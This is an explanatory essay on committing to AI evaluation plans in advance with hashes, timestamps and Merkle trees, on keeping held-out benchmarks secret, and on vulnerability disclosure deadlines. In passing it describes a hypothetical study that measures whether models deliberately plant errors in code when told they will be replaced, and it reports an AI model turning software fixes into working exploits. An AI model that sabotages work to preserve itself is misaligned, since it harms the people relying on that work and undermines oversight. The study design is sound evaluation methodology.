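PRML, a format for recording, before an AI evaluation runs, what it has to achieve, shows how easily two programs can produce different hashes from the same input. Its author, C. Öztürk, wrote the software in Python, then rewrote it in JavaScript and used a set of test files to check that both versions gave the same hashes. At first they didn't. According to *I implemented PRML in two languages*, the JavaScript version wrote a pass mark of 1.0 as 1, put quotation marks around a pair of equals signs, and rounded a 20-digit number, making it 385 too large. The first two changes altered the hash without altering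 the meaning.

Öztürk's solution is to define a standard form for every file, but the rules are still changing, with three versions released on 15 November 2026 alone to correct them. A team with a single plan doesn't need a standard form. It can store several copies of the exact file and the salt, and check that one of the copies gives the right hash before publishing c. If it loses the salt, it can never open the commitment.

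*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a study of language models in worlds with altered laws of physics, publishes the SHA-256 hashes of its five plans, with instructions for checking the plans. Each plan also has its own hash in its header. Adding a hash to a file changes the file's hash, so the check has to leave that line out, and readers need to know exactly which bytes to skip.

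The researchers mark these plans with git tags, which are labels in a version control system. An automatic check recomputes the hashes whenever someone changes the files, which makes edits easy to detect, but git takes its dates from the researchers' own computers.

### Four ways to date a hash

A hash has no date of its own, so someone outside the team has to record when c arrived.

The simplest way is to put c in a public registration and leave out the plan. Readers then have to trust the registry's clock and staff, as with any registration. Registries generally date entries to the day or better, which is enough if the team waits until the next day to run its test. But the operators of some online registries don't vouch for the dates. For example, the documentation for falsify, the program that implements PRML, describes PRML's registry as a convenience index and not a timestamp authority.

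A timestamp authority signs a statement that a hash existed at a given time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The team sends c, but not the plan, to the authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result, and returns it as a token. The token can state its accuracy, down to microseconds. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, their times normally have to be more than two seconds apart to show which came first.

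Readers have to trust the authority's clock and its control of the signing key. A thief with the key could issue tokens for any past date, which would make the genuine tokens worthless too. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that users get tokens from two authorities. A signing key is only secure for a limited time, so a team planning a long embargo should have its token timestamped again later. The token doesn't include the requester's name, so the team should put its own names in the plan.

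An append-only log is a public list that people can add to, but whose existing entries nobody can change without leaving evidence. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs one called Rekor for software signatures. A log fixes the order of its entries but may not date them. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new version no longer returns a signed timestamp, so users have to get one from a separate authority. The year in a log's name is also a poor guide to an entry's date. A sample receipt in the falsify documentation is timestamped 23 August 2026 but points to an entry in a log called "log2025-1".

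The log still helps if someone steals a timestamp authority's key, because the thief would also have to insert a backdated entry among older ones. Readers have to trust the operator to show everyone the same log. Outside parties called witnesses reduce the need for this trust by checking that each new version of the log only adds to the last. Sigstore promised to add them soon after launching the new version, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes them as built in.

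Recording a hash in a blockchain avoids relying on a single organization. Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record that competing computers, called miners, extend by one block about every ten minutes. Peter Todd created OpenTimestamps, a free service that combines many people's hashes into one and puts the result in a Bitcoin transaction. Each block includes a time set by the miner that made it. Todd says in *OpenTimestamps announcement* that this time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

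*Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) proposes a more cautious way to read the date. The reader takes the latest time on the block and several that follow it, then adds two hours to allow for honest mistakes. This date can be too early only if dishonest miners made all of those blocks. If dishonest miners control half of the computing power, the chance that an honest miner made at least one of seven blocks is 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99%.

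Tom Harding objected that dishonest miners could also build a separate chain of blocks. Todd agreed that his formula ignores this, but replied that a reader whose software follows the main chain would reject those blocks. In another discussion, Todd warned that it is hard to prove a Bitcoin date more precisely than to within about a day.

| Method | Whom readers must trust | Precision of the date |
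|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The registry's staff and clock | Usually a day or better |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and its control of the signing key | Often a second or better, as stated in the token |
| Append-only log | The operator or its witnesses, and whoever supplies the time | Order only, unless a timestamp authority adds a date |
| Bitcoin | Miners with most of the network's computing power | About a day |

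A timestamp accurate only to the day can be too coarse for an AI evaluation. If the invented team anchors its plan at noon and runs the test at three, the blockchain can't prove which came first. Anchoring after the test is worse. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), which proposes a way to publish research so that outsiders can dispute it, acknowledges that its own Bitcoin anchor came after the evaluation round and so can't show that the plan existed beforehand.

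For most teams, a token from a timestamp authority and a public registry entry should be enough. The token gives a precise time, and the registry entry gives a second date and links c to the team's name. A team that expects determined critics can add a Bitcoin anchor and wait a day before starting the run.

### PRML

PRML combines several of these methods. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* describes the basic procedure, in which researchers write a short file, hash it, publish the hash, and then run the test. The file includes the metric, the pass mark, the random seed and the dataset's hash. In the falsify documentation's worked example, the pass mark is 0.85 and the file's hash begins 9cb2a71b. Lowering the mark to 0.80 changes the start of the hash to 77559d46, and the program prints "TAMPERED".

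The software can also send the file to PRML's registry, which obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Rekor entry. The file becomes public unless the researchers choose the sealed option, which publishes only the hash and the timestamps. Researchers who choose that option should make sure the file contains something nobody could guess, such as a long random ID.

The project has used PRML for its own test of SynthID-Text, software that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated text. It set six pass marks and timestamped them on 11 October 2026. The results met the marks for 8 of 12 outcomes. The project published its failures, which is encouraging, but its own statement is the only evidence that the main run started after the timestamp.

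PRML is still one person's early work. Öztürk wrote all four versions of the software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between versions written by different people. The project publicly aimed for at least three outside contributors in 14 days and got none. *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* seeks $6,000 for an outside review, partly to find out whether one sealed commitment could open as two different files. That would be a failure of binding, so nobody should rely on the sealed option for anything important before the review. Öztürk also worries that PRML could pass the review and still have no other users.

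### Revealing one test item out of four

With a single hash, the team has to reveal the whole document or none of it. A Merkle tree, which OpenTimestamps also uses to combine people's hashes, lets the team reveal one part at a time. Suppose the team has four test items and gives each its own salt. It computes:

- h₁ = H(salt₁ ‖ item₁), and h₂, h₃ and h₄ in the same way
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
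- root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The team publishes only the root and has it dated. To reveal item 3 later, it publishes the item, salt₃, h₄ and h₁₂. A reader hashes the salt and the item to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. If the team had changed a single character of item 3, the result wouldn't match the published root.

Items 1, 2 and 4 stay secret. However, the reader now knows h₄ and could guess a short item 4 if it didn't have its own salt. The method also works well for large tests, because with 1,024 items the team has to publish only ten hashes alongside the item and its salt.

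Once the root is public, a reader can choose at random which items the team must reveal. The team shouldn't choose them itself, because it could pick the ones that make the test look fair. It should also publish the number of items with the root. Otherwise it could put two conflicting versions of item 3 in a larger tree and later reveal whichever it preferred. If it has declared four items, the extra version takes the place of a real one, and readers will notice when the team has to reveal all four. PRML has no such count yet, but the falsify documentation lists one as an idea for a later version of the format.

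### What a commitment cannot show

A commitment doesn't show that the document is true, or even that it makes sense. The sample PRML file in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* describes a test on credit-default data, but its dataset hash, which begins e3b0c442, is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The hash is presumably a placeholder, but a timestamp authority would still have dated the file. To catch such errors, somebody has to read the document after its release and, where possible, rerun the test.

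A commitment also can't show whether a team had already run the study, so it doesn't prevent PARKing, where a team writes its plan after seeing the results. Vaccaro's signed statement that data collection hasn't begun discourages this but can't prevent it. Commitments to models have the same problem. In the certification process that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes, a company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could build one to pass that audit.

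Special hardware partly solves this problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running an AI system that assesses grant applications inside a secure enclave. Before the evaluation begins, the processor hashes the software, model, scoring rubric and prompt template, then signs the result with a timestamp. An outside verifier compares the signed result with approved hashes that the agency put in a public log when it adopted its policy. This shows that a particular run used the approved setup, but it can't rule out an earlier run on another machine. Stronger remedies are to have a custodian hold the data until the team has committed, or to commit before anyone outside the developer can use the model.

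Conflicting commitments are even easier to hide than conflicting plans in a registry. Their salted hashes look like unrelated random strings, and the team can publish them under different names. Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in a chat last year. A timestamp on the chat log is weak evidence if the person presenting it could have timestamped two conflicting versions at the time. Searching a public log may not reveal the other commitments, since the new version of Rekor has no search index. Sigstore plans a replacement, but a team could still sign each entry with a different identity.

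*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, offers a partial remedy. Every confirmatory audit a team starts uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if the team never finishes it. If the team splits a 5% budget equally among ten audits, as in the Bonferroni correction, each has to pass at 0.5%, and abandoning nine doesn't loosen the threshold for the tenth. Somebody outside the team has to count the audits as they start, so the rule can't cover commitments made in secret. A journal or developer could get around this by accepting only consecutively numbered commitments posted in one named place under the team's own name. A team could still post competing commitments elsewhere, but would gain nothing by opening them.

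A commitment doesn't force the team to open it, and Anthropic's ledger of hashed vulnerability findings has the same problem. If the results embarrass the team, it can withhold the plan and the salt forever, and readers can't tell what the 64 characters of c committed it to. The team can prevent this by giving the plan and the salt to someone who will publish them on a fixed date. OSF's embargo does this automatically, but then the team has to trust OSF with the plan. If the team wants to keep the plan to itself, it can publish a deadline along with c, and readers can treat a commitment still unopened after that date as a failed prediction.

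## Held-out evaluations: what to publish and what to keep secret

A deadline for opening a commitment works for a study that ends, but evaluators who own a held-out test usually want to give the same questions to every new model for years. Publishing the questions by a deadline would end their use as a held-out test. But if the questions stay secret permanently, readers have to trust the owner about what the test contains, who has seen it and whether the answers are right.

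In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content secret. The design includes the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, which testing experts call the construct, and evidence that the scores measure it. The content includes the questions, the answers, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the formula that combines the marks into a score.

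Their case for hiding content rests partly on results like GPT-4's on Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved ten out of ten older problems and none out of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones. They cite the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a working example of the compromise. Its owner keeps the current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They argue that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than the SAT because an evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet sends the company every question.

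Few existing AI benchmarks both let outsiders check the results and keep developers from training on the questions. HELM, from Stanford University, publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring scripts, so anyone can check its results, but developers can also train on its questions. Scale AI hides the questions behind its SEAL leaderboards, but it also sells training data to developers, and outsiders can't tell how closely that data resembles the tests.

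The proposal is weakest on the scoring rule, which Truong and colleagues count as content and would therefore keep secret. An evaluator who keeps the rule secret could pick it after seeing the results, as the invented team could with its three rules for refusals. Truong and colleagues favor secrecy because they think developers tune their models to the public ranking formula of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. They also cite economists who showed that an employer can sometimes get more balanced work by hiding how much each task counts towards a bonus.

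In that economic model, however, the employer announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. An evaluator can do much the same by publicly registering both sets, then using a public random draw to pick one after developers have submitted their models. This prevents developers from tuning their models to the chosen weights and the evaluator from choosing weights to suit the results.

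How much to reveal about how the questions were sampled is harder to decide. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Design* recommends keeping both the questions and the pool they come from private, and warns that a benchmark remains exploitable if its owner only refreshes the questions. A developer who knew the exact template for every question could generate thousands more and train on them. An evaluator can therefore publish who wrote the questions, how it selected them, and some practice questions, but seal the templates.

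### What the registration can state openly

Suppose the invented team builds a held-out set of 200 coding tasks and wants to test several new models for planted errors. Each model attempts each task twice, once with the message about a replacement and once with a neutral message. The team can publish all of the following on the first day.

| Field | The team's public statement | What it prevents |
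|---|---|---|
| Construct | The rise in planted errors when the instructions mention a replacement | Reinterpreting the score once it is known |
| Sampling of items | Six programmers write 300 tasks, and a random draw picks 200 | Picking tasks that one model fails |
| Scoring rule | The error rate under each message, with refusals counted as harmless | Choosing the most convenient rate |
| Item count | 200 | Dropping awkward tasks |
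| Model versions | The exact version, or a rule for which future models qualify | Swapping in a version that behaves better |
| Permitted runs | One for each model, ten models at most | Reporting the best of several runs |
| People with access | The task writers, the custodian, and every company whose servers receive the tasks | Hiding a sponsor's access |
| Retirement date | 31 December 2028 at the latest | Keeping the tasks secret forever |

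The limit on runs matters because repeated scoring leaks the answers, as the coin-flipping team demonstrated, and lets developers choose which results the public sees. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest.

The tasks, the answers and the rubrics (detailed marking instructions) stay under embargo. A general scoring rule can still be public. For example, the public rule can define a planted error as a fault that makes a program return a wrong result, while the secret rubric for task 17 gives the right result. The team should use a hash to commit to all the sealed files, including the rubrics.

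### When to end an embargo that has no fixed end

If the team published its tasks after testing one model, it would need new ones for the next. If the second model then scored better, nobody could tell whether it was better behaved or the new tasks were easier. Reusing the same tasks avoids this problem, but it's hard to know how long they will stay useful. A test can leak in its third month or still be informative in its fifth year, after OSF's maximum embargo has ended.

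Secrecy also decays with use. Truong and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to rotate hidden sets, generate new questions and limit how often any model sees the old ones. The invented team could register these conditions for releasing its tasks early:

- Someone outside the access list has seen the tasks, or they have appeared online.
- The custodian has used up the ten permitted runs.
- Three models in a row have scored so close to the limit of the scale that the test no longer separates them.
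- An audit has found wrong answers in more than 5% of the tasks.
- The team has stopped maintaining the test.

The thresholds are matters of judgment, but the team should set them before it has a score to protect. The custodian should decide whether a condition has been met, because the team has a strong incentive to overlook a leak in a test that took a year to build. If no condition is met, the retirement date still applies, and the team should publicly announce and explain any extension beforehand. Some tests contain material too dangerous to publish at all, and an outside auditor can receive those files instead.

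### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024 without naming the company that had paid for it.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see both the problems and their solutions. However, for a holdout of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

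Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 25% on a benchmark where the previous best was 2%. The version of the paper that thanks OpenAI is dated 20 December, according to *bruce's Shortform*, a forum post that collects the statements made at the time. Epoch didn't explain OpenAI's ownership and access until later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, although Epoch concedes that its contract didn't stop it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

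In the discussion under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. One commenter advised getting that in writing. Even a written promise would have been hard for outsiders to verify, so the holdout mattered. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on the holdout problems, those solutions have probably leaked to the model. But the holdout wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3, so nobody could use it to check that score.

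Epoch has since made this comparison for later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the lower-tier problems outside the holdout and 42% of those in it, but in Tier 4 it solved 25% outside the holdout and 55% in it. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

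These results are mildly reassuring, but they couldn't have ruled out a modest leak. With only 53 lower-tier solutions held out, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a true advantage of 10 points. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar gap for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the held-out ones. If the held-out problems are easier, a leak could raise the score on the visible ones without closing the gap. Running other companies' models on both sets would help, because those companies never had the solutions, so any gap in their models' scores would reflect only difficulty.

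The holdout also did not catch wrong answers. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch had expected far fewer errors. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative.

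The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. Earlier comparisons between models were therefore mostly right, but the original scores overstated how much mathematics was still beyond AI.

Because the problems were secret, very few people could find these errors in the 19 months before the correction. Secrecy didn't cause the errors, since public benchmarks have wrong answers too. Epoch caught some itself, including faults in two Tier 4 problems that it noticed while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. Everyone else could check only the twelve public problems, and an organization is likely to publish samples it has checked carefully. If Epoch had picked those twelve at random, the chance that none had an error would have been 0.58¹², or about one in 700, so a few skeptical mathematicians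 could have reported errors early.

An evaluator can get most of the benefit of public scrutiny by paying outside experts to check the answers confidentially before the first run. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark about dated numbers in Norwegian law, had language models audit a draft of its plan. The models found an item with a wrong answer, an exclusion rule that existed only as a recommendation, and answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read. *norregel* dealt with these problems in an addendum before publishing the plan. Some errors will survive any audit, so the registration should also specify how the evaluator will correct them once scores exist. The fairest rule is to apply every correction to every model and publish the old scores beside the new ones.

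### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and published their questions at once. The questions were ten research problems that they had solved but never discussed in public. They posted encrypted answers on the project's website and promised to decrypt them on 13 February 2026, about a week later.

Posting an encrypted file is like publishing a hash, except that the file contains the answers, so anyone who gets the key can read them. With some common encryption methods, a dishonest organizer can also prepare a file that decrypts to different texts under different keys, so a careful organizer publishes a hash of the answers too. Neither point mattered much here, because mathematicians can check a proof regardless of when it was written.

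The method kept the authors' answers off the internet during that week while letting anyone check the questions for mistakes straight away. But the ten problems weren't a random sample. The authors had tried about 20 on AI systems and discarded any for which a system found an existing answer they hadn't known about. Those trials also put the questions on companies' servers before publication. The authors turned off data sharing for training but noted that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

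OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs all attempted the First Proof problems, according to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026). Scientific American had reported that the answers would decrypt just before midnight on 13 February. OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time, at the start of 14 February. The time of the post doesn't itself prove that the team finished before it could read the answers, although nobody writes ten research proofs in a few minutes. A team can prove this by publishing a hash of its attempts before the answers become readable.

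A timestamp couldn't show that an AI had found the proofs unaided. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was also still in training and solved more problems as the days passed, so the submissions didn't come from one fixed version. OpenAI called the process less clean than a properly controlled evaluation should be.

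The release date didn't show which proofs were correct, either, and the organizers hadn't specified a grading scheme. OpenAI first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably right, then withdrew the claim after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. By 20 February, it believed that at least five of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct.

The organizers changed almost all of this for their next round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the autonomy of the systems in the first round as "not verified". In the second round, the organizers kept the problems secret and ran four systems themselves on rented servers, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. For their preliminary trials, they used services that promised to retain no data. Two or three experts then judged each proof without knowing which system had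 written it. The organizers took donations from OpenAI and Anthropic and disclosed this in the report.

Each problem's author registered a statement about the problem's difficulty and the idea behind the proof. Richard Schwartz, who had adapted his problem from a theorem he had already published, wrote that an AI would have to find its own proof or else recognize his paper as relevant and translate the argument. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his argument. Readers can compare this result with what Schwartz, the person best placed to judge, had expected. Without his statement, a skeptic could have dismissed the result afterwards as mere copying, and an enthusiast could have called it an original discovery.

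Publishing everything after each round means that the next round needs new problems. The organizers had to find ten for the third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, and they also changed the scoring so that a wrong proof could lose points. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, got seven problems right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against pooling the June and October rounds, because both the problems and the scoring differed. Readers therefore can't measure progress between the rounds by comparing the totals.

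Researchers can still use the old problems, but they have to keep the published answers away from the systems they test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test of AI graders from the second round. It blocked the First Proof website and GitHub, then audited the list of sites its systems had visited.

### A 200-item evaluation, from registration to retirement

The hypothetical team wants to reuse its tasks, so it keeps them secret, as FrontierMath does, but publishes the terms of access from the start. It has already run its pilots on separate practice tasks, and outside programmers have checked the answers.

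| Date | Event | Claim an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The team registers the design publicly | The construct, scoring rule, item count and limit on runs date from this day or earlier |
| 18 January 2027 | The team commits to the 200 tasks, answers and rubrics, and has the commitment timestamped | The commitment existed by this date, and any task released later must match it |
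| 20 January 2027 | A custodian takes control of the files, starts an access log and publishes the access list | The custodian confirms who can open the files from now on |
| 25 January 2027 | The custodian runs the model once and publishes a hash of the output | Any output released later must match what existed on this date |
| 8 February 2027 | The team publishes the results and 20 tasks chosen by a public random draw | The paper reports the registered comparison, and the 20 tasks match the commitment and have correct answers |
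| 31 December 2028, or earlier | The team retires the test and publishes everything | All 200 tasks match the commitment, and anyone can recalculate every score |

The team commits with a Merkle tree, so it can reveal 20 tasks without exposing the other 180. If 10% of the answers were wrong, a random 20 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. The 20 tasks are then useless for testing later models, but it is reasonable to give them up to find wrong answers in February instead of 2028. The team should also report the first model's score on the remaining 180 so that later comparisons are fair.

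The row for 25 January provides the least assurance. Readers depend on the custodian's log and any usage records the model's developer has kept to rule out an earlier run. They also can't recalculate the full score until the test is retired, because publishing the programs the model wrote would reveal the tasks.

A real timeline can be much shorter. For example, *norregel* published its plan on Zenodo, a public archive, at 16:18:04 UTC on 16 October 2026, and its first log containing benchmark items begins at 16:30:54. Zenodo provides independent evidence of when the plan was published, but only the author's own logs give the time of the runs. The author also recorded the run protocol and the list of models locally, ten seconds before that log begins, and published them the next day. Readers therefore have independent evidence that the hypotheses came before the results were public, but only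 the author's word that the list of models came before the runs.

Software can do part of the custodian's job. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study that compares AI models' decisions with market prices, hashed its plan, settings and analysis code, and locked the 2026 prices behind a check of that hash. The lock released the prices only to the frozen analyses and recorded every read. It protects honest researchers from accidents but wouldn't stop a determined cheat, who could look up the prices elsewhere. Such a lock would work better for the invented team, whose results exist nowhere else, as long as the custodian controls the software.

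### One early look

Suppose a programmer on the team opens the results on 26 January, the day after the run, and the access log records it. She sees that the model planted errors in 28 of the 200 programs it wrote after the replacement message and in 10 of the 200 it wrote after the neutral one.

The registered comparison is still confirmatory, because the team fixed the tasks, the scoring rule and the statistical test before the run. That holds only if the scoring is automatic or already finished. If people still have to grade some of the programs, the graders should not include anyone who has seen the scores or been told about them. The paper should say who saw the scores, when they saw them, and what was still undecided at that point.

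Decisions the team makes after her visit need a different label. Suppose the scoring program couldn't read 12 programs, 7 from the replacement group and 5 from the neutral group, and provisionally counted them as harmless. On 28 January, the team agrees to exclude them. The registration has no rule for unreadable programs, so the result without them is exploratory, even if the programmer said nothing in the meeting. The team can limit the damage by also reporting the count least favorable to its hypothesis, which treats the 5 neutral programs as planted errors and the other 7 as harmless. The gap then shrinks from 9 to 6.5 percentage points.

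If she noticed that most of the planted errors were in Python, that finding is exploratory too. The team can register it as a prediction for the next model, which nobody has run yet, though a quirk in the Python tasks could produce the same pattern again. She shouldn't write or choose replacement tasks, since she now knows which ones the model fails.

Seeing scores before the team registered would have been much worse. Suppose she had privately run the model on the draft tasks on 8 January and then helped to write the scoring rule. The dates on the registration, the commitment and the custodian's log would all be genuine, but the whole comparison for that model would be exploratory. The team would have to correct its public statement that nobody had run the model on the tasks. It would need new tasks and a new registration to test the same model again, both written by people who hadn't heard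 what she found. It could still use the existing 200 tasks for a confirmatory test of another company's model, provided it disclosed her run as a pilot.

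## Vulnerability findings: disclosure windows and public ledgers of hashes

If held-out test questions leak, the evaluator has to write new ones, but attackers can use leaked details of an unfixed software flaw against everyone who runs the software. Security researchers therefore report a flaw immediately to the people who can fix it and tell everyone else later, which is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication of the details.

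Researchers once let the vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the software) decide when the disclosure window closed. Members of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, did this for over a decade before adopting deadlines. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A vendor lost little by waiting, while its users stayed exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

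The team then began giving vendors 90 days. By July 2025, it had recorded 2,131 flaws under that deadline and published only 95 of them without a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, but other things changed in those years, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement.

### Why 90 days came to seem too long

A long window is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw while the vendor works on it, and AI models have made it more likely that someone will. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand describes reporting a serious flaw in an online store and learning that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher and the companies that distribute Linux agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people had independently found the same class of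 flaw and published it within hours.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* records 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of this increase could come from more people sending reports. But attackers can use the same AI tools as the people who report flaws, and they don't disclose what they find, so a vendor that receives ten honest reports of the same flaw should assume that an attacker knows about it too.

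A fix used to give users some time as well, because attackers needed days or weeks to learn from it. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, its Claude model Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The first exploit took less than an hour, and the Firefox release containing that fix was still 18 days away.

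### The current deadlines

From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met the deadline, held back the details until 30 days after the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) ended this arrangement on 13 November. Silvanovich argues that the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy, and that her team now finds too many flaws to negotiate with vendors over each one. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

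For now, the new rule is stricter than the old one only for vendors that take more than 60 days to fix a flaw. The details of a flaw fixed on day 47 used to appear on day 77, and now they appear on day 90. For a flaw fixed on day 90, they used to appear on day 120, and now they also appear on day 90. The 60-day threshold will drop to 30 days in February, and from 2028 every vendor will have less time than under the old rule.

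Project Zero also abolished a 14-day grace period for vendors that were close to a fix. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The other 60, about 3%, became public without a fix. With no grace period, that share would have been about 15%, unless vendors had worked faster.

A 30-day limit will be much harder to meet. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public table last updated on 3 November 2026, lists 57 reports from that year as closed. Vendors closed 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. They had a 90-day deadline, so they could probably have closed some of the others sooner.

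According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), vendors worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more serious ones. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects software maintainers to burn out and give up. This risk is greatest for open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers.

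Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws the company reports to others, sets shorter deadlines but leaves the company more discretion. The new terms apply to reports from 1 January 2027, and the old 90-day deadline applies until then.

| Term | Project Zero | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deadline | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
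| After a fix | The date stays the same | Full technical details usually follow 30 days later |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Extensions | Five occasions in 12 years | 14 days if a fix is close, more in exceptional cases |
| Effect of severity | None | Sets the deadline |

Despite the smaller number in its column, Anthropic's policy is clearly stricter than Project Zero's only when the vendor has no fix. If a vendor fixes a serious flaw on day 25, Anthropic would normally publish the full details on day 55. Project Zero would publish them on day 60 under its February rule and, from 2028, on day 30.

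The two organizations also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because, it argues, severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But attackers can do more harm with a critical flaw, which is a reason to hurry. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating, which is a weakness because a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium.

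Anthropic also exempts findings that no human has reviewed. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) promises to work out a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no standard deadline of this kind. OpenAI usually publishes only after the vendor agrees, which is close to the practice Project Zero gave up.

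### Announcing that a report exists

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced that it has found a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main aim is to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, since users of those products aren't safe until the fix reaches them too.

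On 3 November 2026, the table listed 44 open reports whose deadline had not passed, 33 of them to Apple. Another six were overdue, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel phones. Outsiders can therefore see that Project Zero reports on its parent company and that Google also misses deadlines.

Willis argues that the announcements don't help attackers, because they leave out anything that would materially help someone find the flaw. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. The table lists more than twenty open reports about Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes image files, and someone with a capable AI model could take that as a hint about where to search. The hint is small, though, because anyone attacking phones would already have thought of image files.

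An entry in this table dates the report but doesn't fix its content. Project Zero could revise its description of a flaw during the disclosure window, and readers would have no earlier version to compare it with. Anthropic's ledger fixes the content but hides the product's name, which Project Zero's table shows.

### What goes into Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software and publishes a hash for each one that it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists what the hashed document contains:

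- the finding's identifier, title and type of flaw
- the project, the exact version of its code, and the location of the flaw
- when Claude discovered the flaw and when Anthropic created the record
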